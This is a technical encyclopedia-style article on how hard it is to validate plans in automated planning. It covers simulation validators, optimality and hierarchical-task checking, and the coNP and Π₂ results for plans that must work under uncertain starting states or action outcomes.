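# The computational complexity of validating plans under uncertainty

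## What plan validation is and how its difficulty is measured

Plan validation is the problem of deciding whether a given plan achieves its goal in a given model of the world. It belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding courses of action. It is sometimes called plan verification, and in papers on probabilistic planning it is usually called plan evaluation.

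When an AI system proposes a plan, such as moving a company's records to a new server, someone has to decide whether to let it go ahead. People usually hope that checking a plan will take less work than devising it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* uses the example of a jigsaw puzzle. Assembling a large one may take a painstaking search, but a look at the finished picture shows whether the pieces are in the right places. Whether plans are as easy to check depends on what is uncertain about the world and on how the planner has written the plan down. Stating this precisely requires terms from planning and from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require.

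### States, actions and plans

Five yes/no variables can describe a simplified version of the server move: *old-on* and *new-on* (the old and new machines are running), *copied* (the new machine holds a complete copy), *retired* (the old machine is out of service) and *data-safe*. A state gives every variable a value and can be written as the set of variables that are true, so the starting state is {*old-on*, *data-safe*}.

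An action has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can carry the action out, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification*, write prec(a) for the precondition of an action a, add(a) for the variables it makes true and del(a) for those it makes false. The action is applicable in a state s if prec(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

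s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

In the example, *start* has no precondition and makes *new-on* true. *Copy* requires both machines to be running and makes *copied* true. *Retire* requires *old-on*, makes it false and makes *retired* true. *Retire* also has a conditional effect, which occurs only if a stated condition holds when the action is taken. If *copied* is false at that point, *data-safe* becomes false.

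The goal is {*retired*, *data-safe*}. The domain model consists of the variables, the actions, the goal and the possible starting states. (Planning papers often use "domain" for only the variables and actions.) A plan in its simplest form is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action is applicable when it is reached and the last state contains the goal. The sequence *start, copy, retire* is valid. The sequence *copy, retire* fails at the first step because the new machine is not yet running. *Retire* on its own can be carried out, but it is not a valid plan because the data is lost.

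There are three separate questions: whether a given plan is valid, whether any valid plan exists, and whether the given plan is the best one, usually in the sense that no valid plan is shorter. For the three-step plan in the server move, a reader can see that the answer to all three is yes. In larger models the questions can differ enormously in difficulty, and answering one may help little with another. A valid plan may still be longer than necessary, and the goal may still be reachable when a particular plan is invalid.

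### The length of the description

A flat representation lists every state and the transitions between them. A factored representation, which many papers call succinct, lists only the variables and gives rules for how actions change them. The five variables of the example allow 2⁵ = 32 states, which are easy to list. Thirty variables allow 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states. At thirty bits per state, a list of the states alone, without the transitions, would fill about four gigabytes, while the variables fit on a page. Doubling the number of variables to sixty squares the number of states but only doubles the list of variables to two pages.

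Real models rarely use every combination, but the number they use still grows steeply. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*, counts the ways of stacking labelled blocks on a table and gets 13 for three blocks, 501 for five and 4,596,553 for nine. The factored description grows only with the cube of the number of blocks.

Complexity theorists measure the work that a problem takes against the length of its description, because the description is what a checker receives. *B6. Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) points out that ordinary search finds a plan in time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of variables. The same search over the same world therefore counts as fast on a flat description and slow on a factored one. Rintanen notes that in the worst case the amount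 of computation is the same for both, and only the input length it is measured against differs. A factored problem in a higher complexity class therefore need not take more time than the flat version of the same problem, although it takes more time relative to the length of its input.

The input to plan validation is the domain model and the plan, so Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, measure its complexity in the combined length of the two. A validator can therefore take more time on a longer plan and still count as efficient. This matters because plans can be very long. A plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so with thirty binary variables the shortest plan has at most 2³⁰ − 1 steps, about a billion, and some models come close to that limit. Checking such a plan in time proportional to its length is efficient by this measure but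 may still take too long to be useful.

### The complexity classes

A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved within a given amount of time or memory. Nearly all the classes below consist of yes/no questions.

P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies the work of an n³-step algorithm by eight, whereas adding one to n is enough to double the work of a 2ⁿ-step algorithm, which is not polynomial. Deciding whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal from a fully known starting state is in P.

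NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a witness, meaning evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example in planning is whether there is a plan of at most k steps, where the plan itself is the witness. If k is written in binary, the witness can be much longer than the input, since the number one million takes only twenty binary digits. Lin and colleagues place the question in NP when k is written in unary, as k strokes, and in the much larger class PSPACE when k is in binary.

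In coNP, by contrast, every "no" answer has a short counterexample that an algorithm can check quickly. "Is this plan the shortest?" is in coNP because a single shorter valid plan refutes the claim. If the claim is true, there is no equally obvious proof, since a proof must somehow rule out every shorter candidate.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy combines the two patterns. Σ₂ (Sigma-2) contains questions of the form "there is an x such that for all y, a quick test succeeds", with x and y of polynomial length. Rintanen's planning example is whether there is a plan of polynomial size that reaches the goal under every contingency. Π₂ (Pi-2) contains questions of the form "for all x, there is a y such that a quick test succeeds". For example, a manager who will learn which machines are out of service before work begins may ask whether every possible pattern of outages allows some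 schedule that meets the deadline. The manager can choose a different schedule for each pattern, whereas Rintanen's question requires a single plan that works for every contingency.

PP and #P concern counting. Suppose that n fair coin flips determine everything uncertain about carrying out a plan, so that 2ⁿ runs are equally likely. "Does the plan succeed in more than half of them?" is a PP question, and the outcome of a single run does not prove the answer either way. The corresponding #P problem is "In how many runs does the plan succeed?", so #P is a class of functions rather than yes/no questions. An algorithm that can ask whether the count exceeds any chosen threshold can find the exact count by binary search, in about n questions. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) cites the underlying theorem that a polynomial-time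 algorithm able to get answers to PP questions in a single step can solve exactly the problems it could solve if it got answers to #P questions that way.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For factored models, deciding whether a plan of any length exists is in PSPACE, even though the plan may be far too long to store. Rintanen describes an algorithm that avoids storing it. To test whether one state can reach another in 2ᵐ steps, the algorithm tries every possible state as the halfway point and tests each half separately in the same way, reusing the memory. With thirty variables, the recursion is thirty levels deep and needs a few thousand bits. The algorithm may also call itself on the order of 2⁹³⁰ times, so it is useful for proving the memory bound but not for finding plans in practice.

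EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. An example from planning is deciding whether some fixed sequence of actions is certain to reach the goal when the actions have unpredictable outcomes and the agent observes nothing along the way. A search for such a sequence has to track the set of states the agent might be in, and recording an arbitrary set takes one bit per state, or 2³⁰ bits with thirty variables.

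### Reduction, hardness and completeness

Placing a problem in a class gives an upper limit on its difficulty. Theorists use reductions to establish a lower limit. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. If Y has an efficient method, then so does X, because we can translate each instance of X into Y and solve it there. So if X has no efficient method, neither does Y. To show that a planning question is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into planning. The reverse translation, from planning into a hard problem, does not show that planning is hard.

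A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also a member. One construction can cover every problem in PSPACE because, by definition, each has a Turing machine that solves it on a polynomially long tape. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. *B7. Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) turns any such machine and its input into a domain model. The model has one variable for each internal state of the machine, one for each position of the head, and one for each combination of a cell and a symbol.

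Each rule of the machine becomes one action per cell. The action's precondition is that the machine is in the right internal state, with the head at that cell and the right symbol written there. Its effects write the new symbol, change the internal state and move the head. The goal is to reach the machine's accepting state. At most one action is applicable at any time, so carrying out actions amounts to running the machine, and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. Rintanen works through a case with three symbols, three internal states and sixteen cells, which needs fewer than a hundred variables. Since the construction works for every problem in PSPACE, plan existence is PSPACE-hard. It is also in PSPACE, by the halving trick, so it is PSPACE-complete. This result goes back to *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994). STRIPS is the classic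 planning language with preconditions, add lists and delete lists.

### What is proved and what is only believed

Goldsmith and colleagues describe how the main classes nest. P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PP. PP lies inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXP, the class of questions answerable in exponential time. The classes Σ₂ and Π₂ contain NP and coNP and also lie inside PSPACE. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, so at least one of the steps between them must be a real increase, but nobody has proved which. They have also proved that PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE. An EXPSPACE-complete question therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for a question complete for coNP, PP or PSPACE, this depends on an unproved conjecture.

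The best known of these conjectures is that P is smaller than NP. Many regard it as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes this analogue as a warm-up to P ≠ NP. It concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and proving it does not settle P ≠ NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's proof had passed a check in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics, but that, by the company's account, no human mathematician had checked it.

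A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no NP-complete, coNP-complete, PP-complete or PSPACE-complete question is in P. It would not settle whether NP differs from coNP or from PSPACE.

All these results concern the worst case. A class label such as "coNP-complete" applies to a question with infinitely many possible inputs, not to a single plan. If the question lies outside P, every algorithm that always answers correctly will exceed any given polynomial time limit on infinitely many inputs. Knowing that the question lies outside P doesn't tell us which inputs these are, and they may be rare, enormous, or unlike anything a planner would produce. An upper limit covers every input, but an algorithm with a running time of n⁵⁰ is impractical even though it is polynomial. Bäckström and Jonsson note that most of the benchmark problems researchers use to test planners are NP-complete or easier, even though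 planning in the languages that describe them is PSPACE-complete.

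## Checking a plan when the world is fully known

If the starting state is known and every action has exactly one outcome, a sequence of actions can unfold in only one way. A validator can check the plan by following that run from start to finish.

### The simulation algorithm

The algorithm keeps track of a current state s and works as follows:

1. Set s to the starting state.
2. Take the next action a in the plan. If s does not contain prec(a), stop and report that the plan fails at this step.
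3. Update s with the effects of a, including any conditional effects whose conditions held in s before the action. Return to step 2 if any actions remain.
4. Report that the plan is valid if s contains the goal, and that it fails at the goal otherwise.

*On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (Nebel and Bäckström, 1994) includes a small example that suits this algorithm. A robot stands in a hall between room A, which has a public phone, and room B, which has a power outlet. It has some coins and an almost empty battery. Suppose the goal is for the robot to have phoned its owner with some news (*informed*) and to have a full battery (*full*).

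The robot can enter a room only from the hall. *Call* requires the robot to be in room A with coins or a phone card, and it uses up the coins. *Charge* requires the robot to be in room B. It fills a battery that is almost empty but damages one that is already full.

| Step | Precondition | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | *hall, coins, almost-empty* |
| 1. Enter A | *hall* | *room-A, coins, almost-empty* |
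| 2. Call | *room-A*, and coins or card | *room-A, informed, almost-empty* |
| 3. Leave A | *room-A* | *hall, informed, almost-empty* |
| 4. Enter B | *hall* | *room-B, informed, almost-empty* |
| 5. Charge | *room-B* | *room-B, informed, full* |

The last state contains the goal, so the plan is valid. If we swap steps 3 and 4, the plan fails at step 3, because the robot tries to enter room B while it is still in room A. If we instead add a second *charge* at the end, the robot can carry out all six steps, but the battery ends up damaged, so the last state doesn't satisfy the goal.

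With n variables, each of an action's three lists (preconditions, additions and deletions) has at most n entries, so testing and applying the action takes at most about 3n elementary operations. The goal test takes at most n more. Validating a plan of k steps therefore takes at most about 3nk + n operations, plus the time to read the conditions of any conditional effects. For thirty variables and a million steps, this is about 90 million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The number of possible states, 2ⁿ, does not appear in the formula because the validator visits at most k + 1 of them. The robot's five-step plan, for example, passes through six of the 512 states that nine variables allow.

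Planning languages usually describe actions with schemas that have parameters, such as "move *robot* from *room* to *room*". With a hundred objects, a schema with five parameters has ten billion instances. The validator only has to check the instances that occur in the plan, and it can check each one by matching the objects to the parameters. Lin and colleagues point out that validation therefore stays in P even when the model consists of schemas.

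### Validators in use

Most planning competitions have used a validator called VAL. It checks plans against models written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the common language of planning research. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004).

By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. In verbose mode it also names the actions that failed and lists the facts that would have to change to satisfy their preconditions. If a precondition joins several conditions with "and", all the false ones must change, and if it joins them with "or", changing one is enough. The tool's web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, gives the example of an action that requires either an open book in the reader's possession or a book that is not worth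 reading. If the reader has a worthwhile book but it is closed, VAL advises making "open" true or "worth reading" false.

This advice does not generally include which actions would make the change, or whether they would disrupt the rest of the plan. The first fault in a plan is easy to find, but Howey and colleagues note that working out a repair is as hard as planning in the worst case. They add that often only one action could supply the missing fact.

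PDDL also allows quantities that change continuously, and simulating a plan then takes more than updating a list of facts. Howey and colleagues used VAL to plan operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery had to stay above a minimum charge while solar power recharged it and activities drained it. Testing the charge only at the start and end of an activity could miss a dip in between, so VAL has to solve differential equations and find where the resulting curves cross the limit.

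One example requires that, at every time t between 0 and 10, either t² − 9t + 14 ≥ 0 or 1 < t ≤ 8. The first condition holds up to t = 2 and again from t = 7, and the second covers the gap, so the requirement is met. VAL can handle polynomials and some exponential functions. If a condition is too complex, the user can tell VAL to assume that it holds, and the verdict then depends on that assumption. The running time derived above applies only to step-by-step changes.

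A validator can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, constructed models in which VAL accepted invalid plans. For example, VAL treated P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB) as the same fact because the names in each pair spell the same thing when run together. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action with no precondition, and it crashed on 111 of the competition problems in their tests. The wrong verdicts did not occur on the competition problems, so testing on those problems alone would have missed them.

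Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a validator using Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They first defined a valid plan in logic. The definition took 50 lines compared with 224 in VAL, although the comparison is rough because the tools support different features. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the model is well formed and the plan meets the definition. If a plan fails, the program returns an error message such as "Precondition not satisfied". In 25 of the 27 benchmark domains, no check took longer than 0.35 seconds, and the slowest check in any domain took about five seconds. The proof does not cover the command-line interface or the code that reads the input files, and no such proof can show that the domain model describes the world accurately.

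*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended this work to plans whose actions take time and may overlap. Its validator sorts the moments at which actions start or end. At each moment, it checks that the preconditions of the actions starting or ending hold and that these actions do not interfere with one another. Between moments, it checks that the conditions of all running actions hold. A plan with k actions has at most 2k such moments, and the validator still simulates just one run. Its verdicts agreed with VAL's on every test problem, and no check took more than a second.

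### Checking that a plan is also the shortest

Validation is easy if "valid" means that the plan can be carried out and reaches the goal. Lin and colleagues prove that validation becomes coNP-complete if the plan must also be as short as possible, even with one known starting state and predictable actions.

After confirming that a plan of k + 1 steps reaches the goal, the validator only has to decide whether any plan of k steps or fewer also does. The answer does not depend on the particular actions in the longer plan.

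Suppose each action is a technician's visit that repairs a certain group of machines, and the goal is for all the machines to work. The visits have no preconditions and never undo each other's repairs. Simulating a plan of twenty visits is trivial, but deciding whether nineteen would have been enough is an instance of set cover, the NP-complete problem of covering a collection of items with a limited number of given groups. With 200 possible visits, there are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose nineteen.

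To prove that checking optimality is hard, we also need to give the checker a valid plan of k + 1 steps, and we must construct it without solving the set-cover problem. One way is to add a chain of k + 1 new actions to the model. These actions must be taken in order. The last one repairs every machine, and the others repair none. The full chain is therefore a valid plan, and it is the shortest one if and only if no k visits repair all the machines.

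Lin and colleagues show that deciding whether a plan is within a given number of steps of the shortest is, in general, as hard as deciding whether it is the shortest possible.

A weaker requirement is that a plan contain no unnecessary actions. For a k-step plan, a checker could leave out one action at a time and simulate the rest, which takes only k simulations. This misses actions that can only be removed together. Suppose the robot enters room B, leaves it and enters it again before charging. Leaving out any one of these moves breaks the plan, but leaving out the last two together does not. The plan has 2ᵏ subsets of actions, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that deciding whether any nonempty subset can be removed is NP-complete.

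### Checking that a plan follows a procedure

Organisations often prescribe how a job should be done as well as what the result should be. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning can represent such procedures. An HTN model contains compound tasks, such as "replace the server", and methods, which are permitted ways to break a compound task into smaller tasks. A plan is valid if it can be carried out and if breaking down the initial task with these methods can produce exactly the plan's actions. A plan that replaces the server and keeps the data safe would still be invalid if it omitted a required backup.

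The plan lists only actions, not the task each one belongs to. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) prove in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that deciding whether a sequence of actions fits an HTN model is NP-complete. They reduce from vertex cover, the problem of choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every line has at least one end at a chosen point.

Their illustration has five points and six lines. We can think of it as a map of five junctions and six streets, and ask whether cameras at three junctions can watch every street. The plan to be checked consists of thirty actions, six copies of an action for each junction. The actions have no preconditions or effects. The procedure requires the following tasks, in any order:

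- six street tasks, one for each street, each of which becomes one action for a junction at either end of that street
- two "no camera" tasks, each of which becomes six copies of the action for a single junction
- twelve filler tasks, each of which becomes one action for any junction.

These tasks produce 6 + 12 + 12 = 30 actions, as many as the plan contains. Since the plan has only six copies of each action, the two "no camera" tasks use up all the copies for two junctions. The street tasks must use the other three junctions, which is possible only if every street has an end at one of them. If so, the filler tasks produce the remaining twelve actions. The plan therefore fits the procedure exactly when three cameras are enough.

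Simulation doesn't help here, because any sequence of these actions can be carried out. The hard part is working out which actions belong to which task. Given a full assignment of actions to tasks, a checker can confirm it quickly, so the problem is in NP. Lin and colleagues add that the problem remains NP-complete even if the procedure is already a partially ordered list of actions. When an action occurs several times, the checker still has to match each occurrence in the plan to an entry in the list.

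Procedures with a fixed order are much easier to check. Behnke and colleagues show that if every method puts its smaller tasks in a definite order, checking a sequence is equivalent to parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar, the kind that describes the syntax of most programming languages. Such parsing takes polynomial time.

Parameters have the opposite effect. They leave ordinary validation in P, but Lin and colleagues prove that they make HTN validation PSPACE-hard. In their proof, a compound task has one parameter for each variable of a separate planning problem, so the parameter values represent a state of that problem. Each method changes these values as one of the problem's actions would. Repeatedly breaking down the task therefore simulates a plan for the separate problem, and the final breakdown yields the short sequence to be checked if and only if the simulated plan has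 reached its goal. Validating this sequence requires deciding whether the separate problem has a plan, which is PSPACE-complete.

### The assumptions behind simulation

The world is still fully known in the HTN and shortest-plan problems, and the extra requirement in each makes them difficult. A plan in such a world has only one possible run, so simulating it shows whether it reaches the goal. This depends on three assumptions.

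Checking a plan with a single simulation requires one starting state. If ten yes/no facts about the start are unknown, there may be 1,024 starting states. Each action must also have only one outcome in any given state. A plan of twenty actions with two possible outcomes each can have more than a million runs. Finally, the plan must put its steps in one order. If the robot returns to the hall after each errand, calling and charging take three steps each, and a plan that doesn't specify how to interleave their steps allows twenty orders. A validator can still simulate any one run quickly, but the number of runs can grow exponentially with the length of the description.

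## Plans that must work from every possible starting state

Suppose the technicians moving the company's records don't know whether the new machine is already running or whether a complete copy already exists, so there are four possible starting states. The plan *start, copy, retire* works from all four, because *start* leaves the new machine running in every case and *copy* then leaves a complete copy. *Retire* on its own works only if there is already a copy, and *copy, retire* works only if the new machine is already running.

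A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that is certain to reach the goal even though the agent observes nothing along the way. Son and Tu (2006), in *On the Completeness of Approximation Based Reasoning and Planning in Action Theories*, define its validity one starting state at a time. From every possible starting state, each action must be applicable when its turn comes, and the goal must hold at the end. Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, use belief states, which are sets of states the agent considers possible. The first belief state contains all the possible starting states. Each action turns the current belief state into the set of states that could result, and the goal must hold in every state of the last one. A validator can therefore run the plan from each starting state in turn, storing one state at a time, or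 run it once, storing a set of up to 2ⁿ states.

In *Planning with Incomplete Information*, Kakas, Miller and Toni call a plan safe if it works from every possible starting state, and weak if it succeeds in at least one possible case. In one of their examples, a patient's blood type is unknown and no action can change it. One injection protects people with type O blood and another protects everyone else, so giving either alone is a weak plan and giving both is a safe one. In another example, turning the ignition key starts a car only if there is petrol in the tank. If nobody knows whether there is, turning the key is a weak plan that assumes there is petrol, and filling the tank first makes it safe.

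### An easy case

The standard example in this field is the "bomb in the toilet" problem. One of n packages contains a bomb, but nobody knows which one, and dunking a package in the toilet disarms any bomb inside it. The plan is to dunk every package in turn. The bomb could be in any package, so there are n possible starting states, and a validator can simulate the plan from each of them. With a hundred packages, this takes a hundred runs of a hundred steps. If every dunking clogs the toilet, the plan also needs a flush between packages, which makes it 199 steps long, but a computer can still easily simulate all hundred runs.

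Now suppose any number of packages may contain bombs. A hundred packages allow 2¹⁰⁰ starting states, about 10³⁰, and no computer could run the plan from each of them. The plan is still obviously valid, because each package goes into the toilet and nothing arms a package again afterwards. A large number of starting states therefore doesn't by itself make a plan hard to check. Checking becomes hard when no such argument is available and the validator has to consider how the unknown facts combine.

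### The proof of coNP-completeness

Deciding whether a plan is valid from every possible starting state is coNP-complete if each action in the domain model has only one outcome in any given state and one can quickly test whether a given state is a possible starting state.

Membership in coNP is the easier half. An invalid plan fails from at least one possible starting state. That state is a short counterexample, because it consists of one value for each variable. A checker can confirm that the state is a possible starting state and then simulate the plan from it, using the algorithm for a fully known world.

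The hardness proof starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. The input is a formula, given as a list of clauses C₁, …, Cₘ over yes/no variables x₁, …, xₙ. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so it is enough to translate any formula into a plan that is valid exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

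The domain model has variables x₁, …, xₙ, whose initial values are all unknown, and a variable u, which is initially false. For each clause Cⱼ, there is an action j with no precondition and a single conditional effect, which makes u true if every literal of Cⱼ is false. No action makes u false again or changes any xᵢ. The goal is for u to be true, and the plan is to perform actions 1, 2, …, m in order.

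Each starting state corresponds to one assignment of values to the x variables. If the assignment makes some clause false, the action for that clause makes u true and the plan succeeds. If the assignment makes every clause true, none of the conditional effects occurs and u stays false. The plan is therefore valid exactly when every assignment makes at least one clause false, that is, when the formula is unsatisfiable. Writing down the model and the plan takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula.

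A small example has the clauses (x₁ or x₂), (not x₁) and (not x₂). Action 1 makes u true if x₁ and x₂ are both false, action 2 does so if x₁ is true, and action 3 does so if x₂ is true.

| x₁ at the start | x₂ at the start | First action to make u true |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | 1 |
| false | true | 3 |
| true | false | 2 |
| true | true | 2 |

The plan 1, 2, 3 reaches the goal from all four starting states, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If we drop the clause (not x₂), the plan becomes 1, 2, and it fails when x₁ is false and x₂ is true. Action 1 has no effect because x₂ is true, and action 2 has no effect because x₁ is false, so u stays false. This starting state is also a satisfying assignment, because it makes both remaining clauses true.

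Each action in this proof is like a remedy that cures a fault only under certain hidden conditions. Validating the plan means deciding whether the remedies together cover every combination of conditions. With two hidden variables, a reader can check the whole table. With a hundred, the table has as many rows as there were sets of armed packages, and unlike in that example, no simple argument covers them all.

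Validating a plan is coNP-hard even when the plan has only one step. Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001) show this in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* by putting all the conditional effects into a single action.

### Two sources of hardness

The proof relies on conditional effects. Its unknown variables are independent, so every combination of their values is a possible starting state. Hardness can also come from the description of the starting states, even when the plan contains no actions.

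Suppose the domain model describes the possible starting states with a formula that is true in exactly those states. Any list of clauses can be turned into such a formula by adding "or u" to each clause. The goal is u and the plan is empty. Every state in which u is true is a possible starting state, and the goal already holds there. A state in which u is false is possible only if its other values make all the original clauses true. The empty plan is therefore valid exactly when the original clauses are unsatisfiable. For the three clauses in the table, u is true in every possible starting state, so the empty plan is valid. Without the third clause, the state with x₁ false, x₂ true and u false is also possible, and the empty plan fails from there.

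If an arbitrary formula describes the possible starting states, it may be hard to tell whether any exist. Eiter and colleagues prove that this makes it NP-complete to decide whether a plan of zero steps can succeed.

If no action has a conditional effect, validation can be hard only if the starting formula is complicated. Each variable keeps its starting value until an action sets it, and then has the value given by the most recent action that set it. Each precondition and each part of the goal is therefore either settled by an earlier action or must follow from the starting formula. The validator can identify which conditions fall into each group in a single pass through the plan.

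When both sources are absent, validation is about as easy as it is in a fully known world. The validator keeps a list of known literals, such as "*new-on* is true", and updates it as follows:

1. Start with the literals that hold in every possible starting state.
2. For each action in turn, reject the plan if any of the action's preconditions is missing from the list.
3. Otherwise, add the action's effects to the list and delete any literals that contradict them.
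4. After the last action, accept the plan if every part of the goal is on the list.

This method is exact if the unknown variables are independent and no action has conditional effects. Because the unknowns are independent, the possible starting states are exactly those that agree with the list, with the unlisted variables taking any combination of values. An action without conditional effects gives certain variables fixed values and leaves the others alone, so the possible states still match the updated list after each step. If a precondition is missing from the list, its variable is either listed with the opposite value or free to take that value, so the action can't be carried out in at least one possible state. The same reasoning applies to a missing part of the goal, so the method rejects a plan only if the plan can fail. It takes about as much work as one ordinary simulation.

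Haslum and Jonsson describe belief states of this simple kind by labelling every variable true, false or unknown. They call an action suitable for the method if it always turns one such belief state into another. Actions without conditional effects qualify, and so do some with them. In the server move, *retire* destroys the data if *copied* is false, but *copied* is already labelled true at that step, so the validator can ignore the effect.

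The method is exact only if preconditions and goals are plain lists of literals. Son and Tu give the example of an action that an agent can carry out whether h is true or false. The action is always possible, but a validator that checks its list for either condition finds neither and rejects the plan. Allowing many such alternatives would bring back the difficulty of the general problem, because the validator would have to decide whether they cover every case.

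A conditional effect can make the method reject a valid plan, even in a small model. Son and Tu use one package, which may or may not contain a bomb, and a toilet, which may or may not be clogged. The plan is *flush, dunk*, and the goal is for the package to be safe. Dunking has the effect "if the package is armed, it becomes unarmed". The validator starts with an empty list of known facts. After the flush, it adds that the toilet is clear. The list doesn't include whether the package is armed, so the validator can't determine whether dunking has its effect, and it leaves the state of the package unknown. It then rejects the plan, although the plan works from all four starting states. Checking the armed and unarmed cases separately removes the error, but splitting the cases by whether the toilet is clogged does not.

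The error also disappears if the modeller describes the effect of dunking as "the package becomes unarmed". This gives the same result in every state as the original description, but without a condition whose truth is unknown. Eiter and colleagues make the same observation about a version with many packages and uncertain clogging. They note that the problem can be solved in linear time, and that it looked hard because their first description forced the solver to examine alternatives.

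When only a few facts are unknown, a validator can run the plan from every possible starting state, whatever the actions do with those facts. In the review discussion of *The Complexity of the Language A* (A is a simple notation for actions with conditional effects), Liberatore confirms that this check takes polynomial time if the number of unknown facts is a fixed constant. He adds that validation also takes polynomial time with many unknown facts if no conditional effect depends on any of them.

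### Uncertain outcomes

An action may also have several possible outcomes in the same state. *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃\*∀\* Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) defines a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that achieves its objective whatever the outcomes. When actions have several outcomes, the number of runs can grow exponentially even from a single starting state, which might seem to make validation even harder.

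Validating a plan is still in coNP when actions can have more than one outcome, provided that each step is easy to simulate. If the plan is invalid, the counterexample is now a starting state together with the outcome of each action. For a plan of twenty actions with two possible outcomes each, this adds only twenty yes/no values. A checker can replay that one run and find where it fails.

We can also see this by moving the uncertainty to the start. Suppose *copy* sometimes fails, and a plan contains it twice. We add two hidden variables, c₁ and c₂, whose values are unknown at the start. The first attempt succeeds if c₁ is true, and the second if c₂ is true. Each attempt needs its own variable because otherwise both would always succeed or fail together. The new plan has predictable actions with conditional effects, and it is valid exactly when the original plan is.

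However, a fully known starting state no longer guarantees that checking is easy. The plan from the hardness proof could start with every variable false and have one extra action at the front that gives x₁, …, xₙ arbitrary values. The validator must then solve the same problem as before. Liberatore makes a similar point about a language in which an action can release a variable to take any value.

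Haslum and Jonsson show that the list of known literals stays exact after an action with uncertain outcomes if the action only destroys information, meaning that the variables it affects may end up with any combination of values. The validator removes those variables from its list. If an action instead delivers a parcel to one of two depots, marking both locations as unknown omits the fact that the parcel must be at exactly one of them.

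### Actions that may be impossible

In all these models, checking whether an action is applicable is easy. Some richer languages let the modeller state rules that every legal next state must obey, and an action is possible only if at least one such state exists. Deciding whether one exists can itself be NP-complete.

The earlier Π₂ example, the manager's question about machine outages, can take this form. The plan is a single action, *schedule*, and the rules require the next state to contain a complete timetable that meets the deadline. The plan is valid only if every possible pattern of outages allows at least one such timetable.

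Someone can still refute the plan by naming one pattern of outages, such as machines 2 and 5 being out of service. This counterexample is short but no longer quick to check, because the checker must confirm that no timetable works for that pattern, which may require searching through a vast number of timetables.

Eiter and colleagues prove the exact results for their language K, in which rules of this kind describe how one state of knowledge leads to the next. They call a domain proper if an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether taking a given set of actions in a given state can lead to any legal next state. Checking that a plan is certain to succeed is coNP-complete in proper domains and Π₂-complete in general.

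The hardness proof for the general case translates formulas of the form "for every assignment to the x variables, some assignment to the y variables makes all the clauses true". The x variables are unknown at the start, and the only action must lead to a state in which the y variables have values that make the clauses true. For example, suppose there is one x and one y, and the clauses require them to be equal. The action is possible from both starting states because y can take the same value as x, so the plan is valid. If a further clause requires y to be true, the action has no legal next state when x is false, so the plan is invalid.

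This second way of failing is easy to overlook. Eiter and colleagues thank Hudson Turner for noticing that a draft of a related paper claimed the coNP limit without assuming that checkers can quickly tell whether an action is possible. Eiter and colleagues expect many practical domains to be proper, and STRIPS models always are, because the effects of an applicable action directly determine the next state. But deciding whether a domain in K is proper is intractable in general, so a modeller who wants the lower complexity has to use restricted kinds of rules.

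### Refuting a plan and confirming it

When each step in a model is easy to simulate, a reviewer can justify rejecting a plan by giving one starting state from which it fails, and anyone can check this by simulating the plan from that state. Justifying acceptance by listing successful runs would require a run from every possible starting state. With thirty unknown binary variables, a counterexample is thirty bits long, while the full list contains more than a billion runs.

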